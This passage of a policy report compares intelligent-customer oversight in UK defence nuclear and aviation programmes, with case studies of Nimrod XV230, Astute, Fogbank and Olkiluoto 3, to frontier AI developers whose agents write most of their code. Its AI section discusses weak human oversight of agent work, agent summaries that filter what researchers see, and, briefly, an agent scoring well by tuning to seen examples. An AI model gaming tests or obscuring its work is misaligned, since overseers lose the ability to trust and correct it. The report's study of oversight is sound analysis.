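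The organisations around these posts have changed more than the posts themselves. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence listed the Submarine Delivery Agency among the core organisations of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise, but a more recent list from the Enterprise omits it. Condition 36 matters whenever a reorganisation could move the engineers who understand a reactor to a different department.

*Building our nuclear nation* (2026), a UK government paper, commits ministers to merging DNSR into ONR, with the first changes due by autumn 2026 and completion by the end of 2028. Ministers have promised a "firewall" for critical national security. S&P Global reported in June 2026 that ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, saw potential benefits in the merger, including a lighter burden on defence duty holders. The government paper also calls for shorter safety cases, but it still expects duty holders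 to own and understand them, rather than rely on consultancies to write them to satisfy regulators.

### Accountability cannot be delegated

Under DNSR's 2024 glossary, an authorisee's accountability "cannot be delegated to any other person, in whole or in part", even informally. The ban on informal delegation matters because responsibility often shifts without anyone deciding to move it, for example when a busy post-holder gets used to signing whatever the designer recommends.

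As in the civil system, the post-holder can still delegate work. DNSR allows the Ministry to assign parts of the design authority function to a third party, as long as its safety management arrangements state clearly which parts. It also accepts that authorisees cannot meet their responsibilities without information and support from others. The Head of the Nuclear Propulsion Project Team can ask Rolls-Royce to maintain the design records, run the calculations and recommend a modification, but the Head remains responsible for that part of the design if the modification turns out to be unsafe.

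Such a rule gives the post-holder a strong reason to find out what they are signing, but not the knowledge needed to do so. A post-holder with too few engineers might be fully accountable for a decision without having a good way to make it.

### Can the Ministry judge a firm whose expertise it borrows?

In Annex F of its guidance, DNSR says that the Ministry's design authority should have enough suitably qualified and experienced people to act as intelligent customer. If the design authority's expertise is "limited", it may seek outside help, for example from the responsible designer. But the Ministry must keep control of the overall requirements and decide whether to approve a design, modify it or withdraw it from service.

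These expectations are hard to reconcile if the shortage is severe. DNSR defines an intelligent customer as one that can technically assess the designer's output, but does not say how little expertise a team can have and still do this. The expectations are probably best read as allowing borrowed engineers to add expertise to a team that already knows what to ask, but not to replace that team.

Suppose Rolls-Royce proposes to leave out a backup pump because the firm's calculations show that the remaining pumps can cool the reactor. The Ministry has one engineer who understands the subject and borrows two more from Rolls-Royce. They can explain the method, find the test data and point out which assumptions matter most. But they learned the method at Rolls-Royce and will probably return there. Even if they are honest, they may not question an assumption that everyone at the firm has made for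 twenty years. Their advice helps the Ministry understand the calculation but is weak evidence that the calculation is right.

DNSR partly answers this in its guidance on further condition 5. When the Ministry relies on a responsible designer's own processes, it must retain the approval role at all times. At each stage of the project, it should also commission a peer review of the safety analysis by people independent of the organisation delivering the design. The reviewers report to the design authority, which must then show that it has taken ownership of the analysis. The safety documents must identify where the Ministry is relying on the designer's internal reviews and how it oversees them. The project reaches a milestone when the authorisee approves the design, not when the designer finishes its own process.

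For the missing pump, the reviewers might repeat the calculation with a different computer code or check whether the tests covered a submarine at a steep angle. Such reviewers are hard to find. Rolls-Royce is the only supplier of the propulsion systems, and secrecy limits who can see the designs, so many of the best-qualified reviewers have presumably worked there. A former employee with no stake in the project is still a better check than a current employee on loan.

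DNSR's inspectors have a similar problem. Some naval components follow special design codes because the usual engineering standards do not suit a submarine. Some of these codes give guidance instead of firm rules, and DNSR concedes that inspectors assessing a design under one of them could need to understand it in as much detail as its designers do. It suggests that inspectors instead build trust with the authorisee and its internal safety authorities, and gain assurance through "a number of probing questions". But if the Ministry relies on Rolls-Royce for its understanding, the regulator's confidence also depends partly on Rolls-Royce.

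An experienced engineer could find serious weaknesses in an analysis by asking good questions, even without being able to repeat it. For a non-standard code, DNSR tells its assessors to find out why the usual standards are unsuitable, whether the best available test data supports the code, and whether the designers left enough margin where the data is thin. They should also check that nobody has tailored the code to justify an existing design.

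The Ministry also knows things that the designer may not. DNSR warns that losing power on a submarine at sea can put lives at risk as effectively as a nuclear accident, so a protection system that shuts the reactor down too readily could endanger the crew. How many false alarms to accept in exchange for faster protection depends on how the Navy uses the boat, and the Ministry can judge proposals on questions like this with real authority. It is much less able to judge whether a complicated heat calculation is correct, and for that it needs either its own specialists or reviewers independent of the designer.

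### How military aviation treats design firms

The Ministry divides responsibility for its aircraft in a similar way, but with more direct regulation of the designers. The Military Aviation Authority, which the Ministry created after the loss of a Nimrod aircraft in 2006, publishes its rules as Regulatory Articles. Regulatory Article 1015 makes a named individual responsible for type airworthiness, meaning the safety of the design that all aircraft of one type share. This person is usually the Type Airworthiness Authority in the Ministry's team for that aircraft.

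The design firms come under separate articles. Regulatory Article 5850 requires a firm seeking approval under the Design Approved Organisation Scheme to show the regulator that it has competent staff and a system for assuring its design work, including independent checks that a design meets its requirements. The approval covers only a defined scope of work. Regulatory Article 1014 provides for a coordinating design organisation, which brings together the work of the firms that designed parts of an aircraft.

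If an aircraft manufacturer proposes a stronger wing fitting, the Type Airworthiness Authority therefore already knows that a regulator has examined the manufacturer's design system. The head of the submarine reactor team has no equivalent approval of Rolls-Royce as a designer to rely on, and has to establish the firm's competence through the contract and the Ministry's own oversight. An approval shows that a manufacturer has a sound way of working, but the manufacturer can still get a wing fitting wrong, so the Ministry's post-holder still has to decide whether the argument for this particular fitting is good enough.

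### Why the defence model is closer to a frontier developer

In the civil system, the design authority belongs to the company that runs the plant, but a naval base commander depends on a design authority elsewhere in the Ministry, and that authority depends on Rolls-Royce. A warning about a component may have to pass through three organisations before it reaches the people working next to the reactor. This is one reason DNSR makes cooperation a formal condition.

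The Ministry's design authority can withdraw a reactor or weapon from service, whereas ONR requires a civil design authority only to be able to recommend that a running plant shut down. Outside enforcement is weaker in defence, however. DNSR belongs to the same ministry as the people it regulates, and an authorisee who disputes its decisions can ultimately appeal to the defence secretary. Because the Ministry is part of the Crown, ONR cannot prosecute it and can only issue a formal censure or notice. The planned merger would at least put the regulator of these designs outside the Ministry.

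For a frontier developer, the most relevant difference is how long the dependence lasts. ONR expects a new civil licensee to absorb the vendor's knowledge until it depends on the vendor much less. DNSR accepts that a responsible designer may hold the detailed knowledge for the whole life of a reactor or weapon, as long as the Ministry can specify the work, assess it and refuse it. A developer whose AI agents write most of its training code is closer to the Ministry's position, because its staff may never learn all the detail and the agents' share of the work may well grow.

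The executive approving a model release would resemble the Head of the Nuclear Propulsion Project Team, who is personally accountable for a design produced mostly by people outside the Ministry. When the developer's engineers ask one agent to explain what another agent changed, they are in effect relying on the designer's expertise. DNSR's rules would permit this but would also call for a review independent of whoever did the work. A second agent running on the same underlying model might share the first one's mistakes, much as two engineers from the same firm might.

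Rolls-Royce also has a formal duty to maintain its knowledge of the reactor for decades, and the Ministry can question the engineers who made a decision. An AI agent, however, may keep no memory of why it wrote a piece of code once the task is over. Unless the developer recorded the reasons at the time, the Ministry may have no designer to ask.

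## What happened when organisations lost design knowledge or stopped checking contractors' work?

Organisations that lost design knowledge, or stopped checking the firms that had it, have usually faced delays and extra costs. In one British case, 14 people died when the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 was lost. The other cases here are the Astute submarines, an American warhead material known as Fogbank, and the Finnish reactor Olkiluoto 3. In each case, investigators concluded that somebody knew too little about a design or checked too little of other people's work, though they also found many other problems.

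### Nimrod XV230 and its safety case

On 2 September 2006, XV230, an RAF Nimrod maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing everyone on board. An RAF board of inquiry ruled out enemy action and concluded that fuel had probably come into contact with a duct carrying very hot air through the lower fuselage, in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system. The defence secretary then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

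Haddon-Cave found that the manufacturers had introduced three design flaws, one each when they fitted the hot duct in about 1969, added to the hot-air system in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The best chance to catch these flaws came between 2001 and 2005, when the Ministry of Defence commissioned a safety case for the aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to the firms that had designed it, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

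BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". One of these was H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and, according to Haddon-Cave, deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry conference that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

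The project team could have discovered much of this by reading the reports it had bought from BAE. Haddon-Cave found that the team had not read them carefully or otherwise checked the work. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without adequate supervision, and had not followed its own safety plan. When the team took over the remaining hazards in the third phase, it classified H73 as "tolerable", which was plainly wrong. QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports.

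QinetiQ was there to provide an independent check but failed to do so. David (2012), in *Challenges for MoD ISAs*, a presentation on the Ministry's independent safety auditors, picks out two points from the review that may help explain why. Nobody had made QinetiQ's role clear, and the company was anxious to stay on good terms with the project team and not lose business. An adviser in that position may be independent of the designer but still depend on the customer, who does not want to hear that the work is unfinished.

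The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss did not contribute to the safety case either. Haddon-Cave said in his 2017 speech that very few of them even knew it existed. Those preparing it mostly assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the task became collecting documents to confirm this. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, an account by a safety specialist who met Haddon-Cave during the inquiry, notes that he called the result an "archaeological" exercise. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call, but nobody considered what it meant for the safety case.

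### What the review concluded about intelligent customers

Haddon-Cave concluded that the project team had failed to act as an intelligent customer "at any stage" and had "outsourced its thinking". He also found that a properly prepared safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Most of the team's failings were lapses of attention. Someone with modest technical knowledge could have noticed that BAE had not finished work on 40% of the hazards, and asked why.

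Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, told an oil and gas conference that outsourcing could be sensible, but only with rigorous contracts and a customer that remained intelligent. He thought the Ministry had gone too far, and Taylor's *Two major reports on UK defence acquisition, two contrasting visions of reform* reproduces four reasons from the review. The habit of outsourcing was wearing away the armed forces' ability and confidence to think for themselves, undermining their ability to act as intelligent customers, and draining skilled people into industry. Much of the work might also have been done better and more cheaply in-house.

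The review therefore recommended that the Ministry of Defence bring safety cases in-house, rename them "risk cases" and give front-line operators and maintainers a major part in writing them. Bob Ainsworth, the defence secretary, accepted that the Ministry had failed in its duty, and the government adopted almost all of the 84 recommendations. One result was the Military Aviation Authority.

### Objections to the Nimrod findings

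BAE accepted much of the criticism. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company apologised and took full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. But it also maintained that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This claim has some merit, because most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it properly, and Haddon-Cave and the coroner disagreed about where the fuel had come from. Haddon-Cave thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source, and a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely.

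The uncertainty about where the fuel came from makes little difference to the finding about the safety case, because Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot duct ignited it, and H73 was the hazard of a fire from that duct. British and American military and civil investigators had also confirmed the main conclusions of the RAF's inquiry.

Another objection concerns when the Ministry's decline began. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of his review, Haddon-Cave traced it to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998. The Ministry's logistics organisation then had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years while being repeatedly reorganised. The Ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF and weakened its airworthiness audits. In 1998 a review team warned that the Nimrod force was short of people and experience, but officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed,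 crew-room level, emotive comment".

An anonymous critic disputes this date in *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*. The critic blames a 1987 RAF policy that took effect in 1988, and claims that Haddon-Cave had this evidence and ignored it. The critic also defends George Baber, the head of the Nimrod project team, whom the review criticised by name. The critic argues that Baber should have inherited a continuing safety case programme, and that he did more than his predecessors by commissioning a safety case at all.

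The critic refers to numerous audits without quoting them, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this claim. If the earlier date is right, some of the blame belongs to officials who had left long before the accident, and the Ministry's ability to oversee airworthiness took closer to twenty years to decay than eight. The earlier date would not make the 2004 sign-off more defensible. Haddon-Cave treated the cuts as a significant cause of the accident and accepted that they partly explained Baber's failures. A project leader who spends most of the week finding savings may not read a long hazard report, even if he is well qualified to understand it.

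People also disagreed about the remedy. Bernard Gray, a former adviser to the defence secretary, published a review of defence procurement in the same month as Haddon-Cave's. According to Taylor, Gray thought that only the private sector could supply much of the talent the Ministry needed, and proposed that a company run its procurement organisation. The government rejected that proposal. Gray's report hardly mentioned safety, but his point about talent is a problem for anyone who wants to bring work in-house, because the Ministry would have to compete with industry to recruit and keep people. The first Nimrod safety case cost a little over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Consultancy fees for a second one were more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101.

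### How the Ministry stepped back from the Astute submarines

Until the 1990s the Ministry was the design authority for Britain's nuclear submarines and had hundreds of engineers and designers working on them. About 50 of its staff worked at the Barrow-in-Furness shipyard, checking the builder's work on the Vanguard class, which carries the Trident missiles. The yard built the Vanguards within their approved budgets, but the Ministry believed the yard had made excessive profits. Ministers also wanted a smaller government, and officials thought a strong private contractor could manage the next class, the Astutes, for less.

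The Director Submarines at the Ministry later asked RAND, an American research organisation, to work out what had gone wrong. *Learning from Experience* (2011) drew on a review of the records and interviews with people from the Ministry and the shipyard. It found that the Ministry had adopted a policy it called "eyes on, hands off". In 1997 the Ministry signed a £2.4 billion contract with GEC Marconi to design the Astute class, build three boats and support them in their early years of service. The contract set a maximum price, and the company had to pay any costs above it. It also made GEC Marconi the design authority, although the company had never designed a submarine.

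The Ministry cut its team at the yard from 50 people to four. It had assumed that its experienced engineers would move to the contractor along with the responsibility, but many had already retired or changed careers. Nobody in Britain had designed a nuclear submarine for almost 20 years, and the yard's workforce had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. RAND concluded that the Ministry was ceasing to be an intelligent customer and the industry an intelligent provider.

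The contract tied some payments to how much pipe, cable and ventilation the yard had installed. The yard therefore installed them before the designers had finished deciding where they should go, and later had to rip much of it out. Nobody competent was watching the work; an experienced overseer on site would almost certainly have noticed the problem, but might not have been able to stop it under this contract.

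The programme had no full master plan and no effective way of tracking progress, so neither side knew how far behind it was. The extent of the trouble emerged in summer 2002, more than five years after the contract, when the programme was over three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. By 2009, according to figures RAND took from the National Audit Office, the estimated cost was £1.35 billion (53%) above the original price, and the first boat was 57 months late.

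### Rebuilding the Ministry's expertise

The Ministry renegotiated the contract in 2003. It added about £430 million and took back much of the financial risk, while BAE Systems, which had taken over GEC Marconi's defence business, absorbed about £250 million of the overrun. The Ministry also brought in Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, which assigned about 100 experienced designers and managers to the project. About a dozen worked in Barrow, and the rest produced detailed drawings from the United States over a secure link. An Electric Boat employee eventually became BAE's project director for Astute.

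The Ministry expanded its presence at Barrow to more than 30 people, who could make decisions about changes as well as report on progress. It decided to become the design authority again from the fourth boat onwards, and to take over that role for the first three once they entered service. It also cut the detailed technical requirements for those three boats from about 13,000 to about 3,000, because the original list contained conflicts that the contractor could not resolve. RAND judged that the programme was by then heading in the right direction, though some interviewees still complained that the yard was not applying the lessons of the first boat to the later ones.

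*Learning from Experience* distinguishes between an intelligent customer, who understands what a decision will lead to, and an informed customer, who knows how the work is going. The Ministry was no longer either. It had accepted that modern design software would save a great deal of labour, but the software needed extensive adaptation for a submarine and increased costs. More staff at the yard could have told the Ministry sooner that the drawings were late, but to doubt the promised savings in 1997, it would have needed someone who had used such software on a design as dense as a submarine.

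RAND attributed only part of the overrun to the Ministry's withdrawal. The long gap between designs would have caused trouble under any arrangement. The shipyard changed owners three times in less than five years, and the design team worked in the south of England, far from the people who would build the boats. Both sides had also agreed a price that was too low, partly because they feared a new government would cancel the programme. To reach that price, they cut the reserve for unexpected problems from £451 million to £133 million. Many of RAND's sources had departments or careers that stood to gain from a larger role for the Ministry. Even so, the Ministry's reversal of its own policy in 2003, at considerable expense, is fairly convincing evidence that its withdrawal had caused problems.

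### Fogbank and the limits of written records

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for the Trident missiles on American submarines. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s, then closed the plant and demolished it in the 1990s. Around 2000 the government decided to refurbish the warheads, which required new Fogbank. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, had to build a new plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and relearn how to make the material.

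*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the delays. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, quoted its finding that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left. Fox News reported that work on the warheads had to wait while experts searched the surviving records. Problems with Fogbank added $69 million to the cost. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

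Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the W76, later explained part of the difficulty in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. Staff followed the historical process as closely as they could, but what they made was not good enough. They eventually found that modern cleaning methods had removed an impurity from one of the ingredients. Older methods had left it in, and the finished material needed it. The original workers had made good Fogbank for years without knowing that it depended on this impurity.

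The surviving records did not contain the missing fact, and more complete ones would not have either, because the original staff did not know it. Keeping those staff would have helped with much else, such as judging how the material should look at each stage, but they would probably have been as puzzled as their successors when the cleaner ingredient failed. The original plant produced Fogbank successfully even though its staff could not fully explain the process. The gap in their knowledge appeared only when someone changed a part of the process that seemed unimportant.

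Before Astute, craftsmen at the Barrow shipyard worked from drawings with little detail and used years of experience to decide how to build what the drawings showed. The drawings were a sufficient record only while those craftsmen were there to read them. RAND found that when new software produced drawings with detailed instructions, this also caused delay and confusion, because the remaining workers were not used to following them. In the Nimrod safety case, by contrast, BAE and the project team had plenty of documents but had not thought hard enough about what they meant. Britain's Health and Safety Executive seems right, in *Intelligent customer capability*, to treat retaining "corporate memory" as essential to an intelligent customer and to connect it with staff turnover and succession planning, not just with filing.

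Not everyone accepts that lost knowledge was the main cause of the Fogbank delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, objected when the journalist Ralph Vartabedian cited the case as evidence that the weapons laboratories were losing their expertise. It argued that GAO's findings showed terrible management, not a shortage of technical ability. GAO did criticise NNSA for badly managing one of the programme's highest risks. The Arms Control Association listed the causes as an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and weak oversight, but not lost knowledge.

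NNSA's own explanation, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, falls between the two. The agency described the difficulties as normal for a new production line making a complex material, but admitted that the loss of experienced people had made the job harder. It had since solved the problems, and considered the new Fogbank at least as good as the old. These explanations are compatible, because an agency that no longer understands a process is likely to underestimate how long it will take to restart and set an unrealistic timetable. The case also shows that an organisation can recover lost knowledge if it has capable scientists, money and time. NNSA could tolerate a year's delay in delivering a warhead, but that would be much harder for an organisation dealing with a fault in something it was already operating.

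### Contractor control at Olkiluoto 3

In 2003 the Finnish power company TVO ordered a reactor for its Olkiluoto site from a consortium of the French firm Areva and the German firm Siemens. The reactor was an EPR, the type now under construction at Hinkley Point C. TVO bought it under a turnkey contract at a fixed price of about €3 billion but, as the licensee, remained responsible for safety. TVO expected the reactor to start generating electricity in 2009.

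Problems appeared soon after construction began. The concrete for the slab beneath the reactor building contained more water than the designers had specified, which can make it less durable. A Polish subcontractor made faulty welds and misplaced some openings in the steel liner, the leak-tight layer inside the reactor building. STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, appointed an investigation team, which reported its findings in *Management of Safety Requirements in Subcontracting During the Olkiluoto 3 Nuclear Power Plant Construction Phase* (2006).

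The investigators found that the plant supplier had chosen subcontractors with no experience of nuclear construction. It had not made clear to bidders how nuclear work differs from ordinary building work, and it had then given the subcontractors too little guidance and supervision. A firm that has poured concrete for bridges may see no harm in adjusting the mix so that it pumps more easily, but on a nuclear site it needs permission first. The main fault was in how the supplier acted as a customer of other firms, and TVO was too slow to notice and correct it.

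STUK did not find that the defects had made the plant unsafe. Inspectors discovered them during construction, the companies repaired the liner, and tests showed that the slab was strong enough. The checking at Olkiluoto therefore worked, though late and at some cost. The regulator had its own engineers and could refuse to let work continue, whereas nobody outside the Nimrod programme could reject its safety case.

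Poor control of subcontractors explains only part of the outcome. The reactor began regular production in April 2023, about 14 years late, and common estimates put its total cost at around €11 billion. Areva had started building before it finished the detailed design, and Finland had not built a reactor for decades. The supplier later had long disputes with STUK over the control systems and with TVO over who should pay for the delays. The 2006 investigation could cover only the earliest of these problems.

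### What four failures can prove

All four cases are well known because they went badly, so they cannot show how often relying on outsiders for design knowledge gets organisations into trouble. Estimating that would require comparing them with organisations that outsourced just as much and did well, and with others that kept their experts and failed anyway. Airlines are an example of the first group, since they safely fly aircraft whose detailed design only the manufacturer understands.

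The Nimrod belongs partly in the second group. Its design flaws survived for decades while the RAF had a chief engineer and a much stronger engineering organisation than in 2004. Doing work in-house also did not guarantee that it was done well, since the project team's own staff made the final mistake about H73. Haddon-Cave said in 2017 that the safety case was "entirely outsourced", but his review records that the Ministry's team did the third phase itself.

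The comparison between the Vanguard and Astute classes is more useful, because the same ministry bought both from the same shipyard. Vanguard had 50 government overseers and came in within budget, while Astute had four and did not. But almost everything else changed too, including the main contractor, the type of contract, the design software and the time since the last design. RAND also drew lessons from five submarine programmes in Britain, the United States and Australia, which reduces the risk of relying on one bad example. However, it mostly looked for ways to control costs, and did not test whether customers with more in-house knowledge got safer submarines.

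The evidence that in-house knowledge prevents accidents is thinner than it first appears, because only the Nimrod case involved deaths. Fogbank and Astute were mainly failures of schedule and cost, and at Olkiluoto the inspectors caught the defects in time. Other inquiries offer some support. An assistant chief inspector of railways told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", as Haddon-Cave recounted in his 2017 speech. Haddon-Cave also found a dozen parallels between the Nimrod and the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003, including the dangers of outsourcing to contractors. However, these conclusions are not fully independent. Haddon-Cave acknowledged a "huge debt" to Cullen's work, and an investigator who has studied earlier disasters will tend to look for the same causes.

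The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that customers who understand and check the work find serious problems earlier. The Nimrod team did not find out in 2004 that its safety case was unfinished, although the information was in reports it had paid for. The Ministry took more than five years to learn how late the Astutes were, and would almost certainly have learned sooner with its old team at the yard. At Olkiluoto, people who knew what nuclear concrete should contain found the fault while there was still time to deal with it. Fogbank supports the claim less well, because even the experts had not known about the impurity.

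Knowledge also seems of little use without the time and authority to act on it. The Nimrod team had people who could have understood BAE's reports, but their superiors were pressing them for savings. On Astute, RAND was not sure what the Ministry could have done even if it had known about the problems from the start. The Ministry had given the contractor authority over the design, and feared that requesting any change would give the contractor a reason to raise the price.

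## How much of the development work do AI systems do, and what do staff still understand?

AI systems now write nearly all the new code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They also do a large and growing part of the daily research work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. People at both companies still set research priorities and decide which models to release. Outsiders know much less about how well those people understand what the AI systems have built, because the companies have mostly measured output, speed and success.

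Figures on AI's share of development work tend to combine four activities: writing code, choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what ships. An agent might write all the code for an experiment that a person chose, and the person might then accept the agent's interpretation of the results without looking at the data. A single percentage would not show that the person chose the experiment but left the interpretation to the agent.

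### Writing code

Anthropic published its latest figure for how much of its code Claude writes while preparing to list on the stock market. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a French trade press article about the filing, gives the figure as 90% in its headline. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news item on an amended version of the filing, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

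Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave an earlier figure for Claude's share of the code, more than 80% for May 2026. Anthropic took the lines that engineers had merged into its production codebase, the shared code that the company runs, and calculated the share it could trace to Claude. This probably understated Claude's share, because the tracing had gaps and the remaining lines included code generated by ordinary programs, which nobody wrote by hand either. Anthropic's leaders had already put the share at 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code, so part of the apparent rise since May could come from a wider count.

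The two numbers in the filing are also hard to reconcile. If output per engineer rose 45-fold and Claude wrote 90% of it, the other 10% would be 4.5 times what an engineer produced in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct agents are surely not writing that much more by hand than before. Claude's true share may be closer to 98%, much of the remainder may be machine-generated in some other way, or the two figures may count different things. By Anthropic's earlier measure, a typical engineer's output in the second quarter was 8 times the 2024 level. A rise from 8 to 45 times in one quarter would be more plausible if the measure had changed.

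Line counts also treat all code alike. A script that draws charts might run to a thousand lines, while a one-line change to a reward check could alter how the model behaves. Anthropic said its 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a reason for this in October 2025: AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. It guessed that having AI write 90% of a company's code would less than double its engineers' productivity. That guess is out of date because models have improved so much since then, but the reasoning still applies.

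The best outside estimate of the gain is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. Even the top of the range is far below 45. Either most of the extra code contributes little to better models,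 or something else, such as computing power, is limiting progress.

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. That figure is two years old and covers all of Google, so it is weak evidence about Google DeepMind, which trains the company's frontier models.

### Choosing experiments

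Anthropic's figures for research are much lower than its figures for code. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision in August 2026, a month before the 90% figure, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so it depends on what those models count as leading a piece of work. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026) reported that the company would publish such measures regularly, which should at least show the trend if the method stays the same.

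An earlier Anthropic project suggests how much research agents can take over. In April 2026 the company gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them in experiments they designed themselves, and shared their findings with each other. Anthropic scored them on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

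Anthropic has also tested whether Claude picks better next steps than its researchers do. Staff found 129 moments in real working sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

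Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so these figures do not show that Claude has better judgement overall. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An experienced researcher would therefore lose a lot by always following Claude's advice, but might benefit from asking it for a second opinion when stuck.

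OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of the company's agents by type of work. High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes. This is consistent with people still making the plans, but agents could have considerable influence on what researchers decide to do while writing very few tokens about it. An agent can advise dropping a line of research in one sentence, whereas the code for a single experiment could fill many pages.

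Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Decisions about how to do the work include many that a design authority would want to know about, such as which data to leave out or what to do when a calculation fails. The users came from many occupations, so the sessions are only indirect evidence about frontier developers.

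### Running experiments and interpreting the results

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company counts eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday, whatever the agent achieves. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record that month, though OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power than in 2025.

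A November follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finished research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

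Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These rates apply only to tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Researchers may not give an agent tasks they expect it to fail, so the rate for all research tasks would probably be lower. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Anthropic also had a Claude model judge its sessions, and reported that Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of the most open-ended ones in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These AI graders may well be accurate, but someone has to check them against human judgement before relying on the results.

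OpenAI also found that over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the six months to July involved at least one human intervention. This is mildly encouraging for human understanding, because a researcher must have followed some of the work to step in usefully. As agents finish more long tasks unaided, researchers will have fewer reasons to look at how the work was done.

It is harder to measure how much of the interpretation of results AI systems do. OpenAI says that people judge which ideas and results to pursue, and Anthropic includes "which results to trust" among the judgements where people still have an advantage. In practice, producing a result is hard to separate from interpreting it. For example, an agent that monitors a training run selects which irregularities to mention, so a researcher who reads its summary sees only those.

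Scientists who use agents to rewrite research software have already met this problem. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes several projects in which people defined the goals and tests while agents wrote the code. Problems included an incorrectly scaled correction factor, and plausible test results were not enough to show that the code was correct. One researcher wanted an agent to speed up a program that assembles a genome from short fragments. The researcher first built separate training and validation datasets, so the agent could not score well merely by tuning the program to examples it had seen. The researcher had to understand how a result could mislead, but did not need to write the faster code.

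### Deciding what ships

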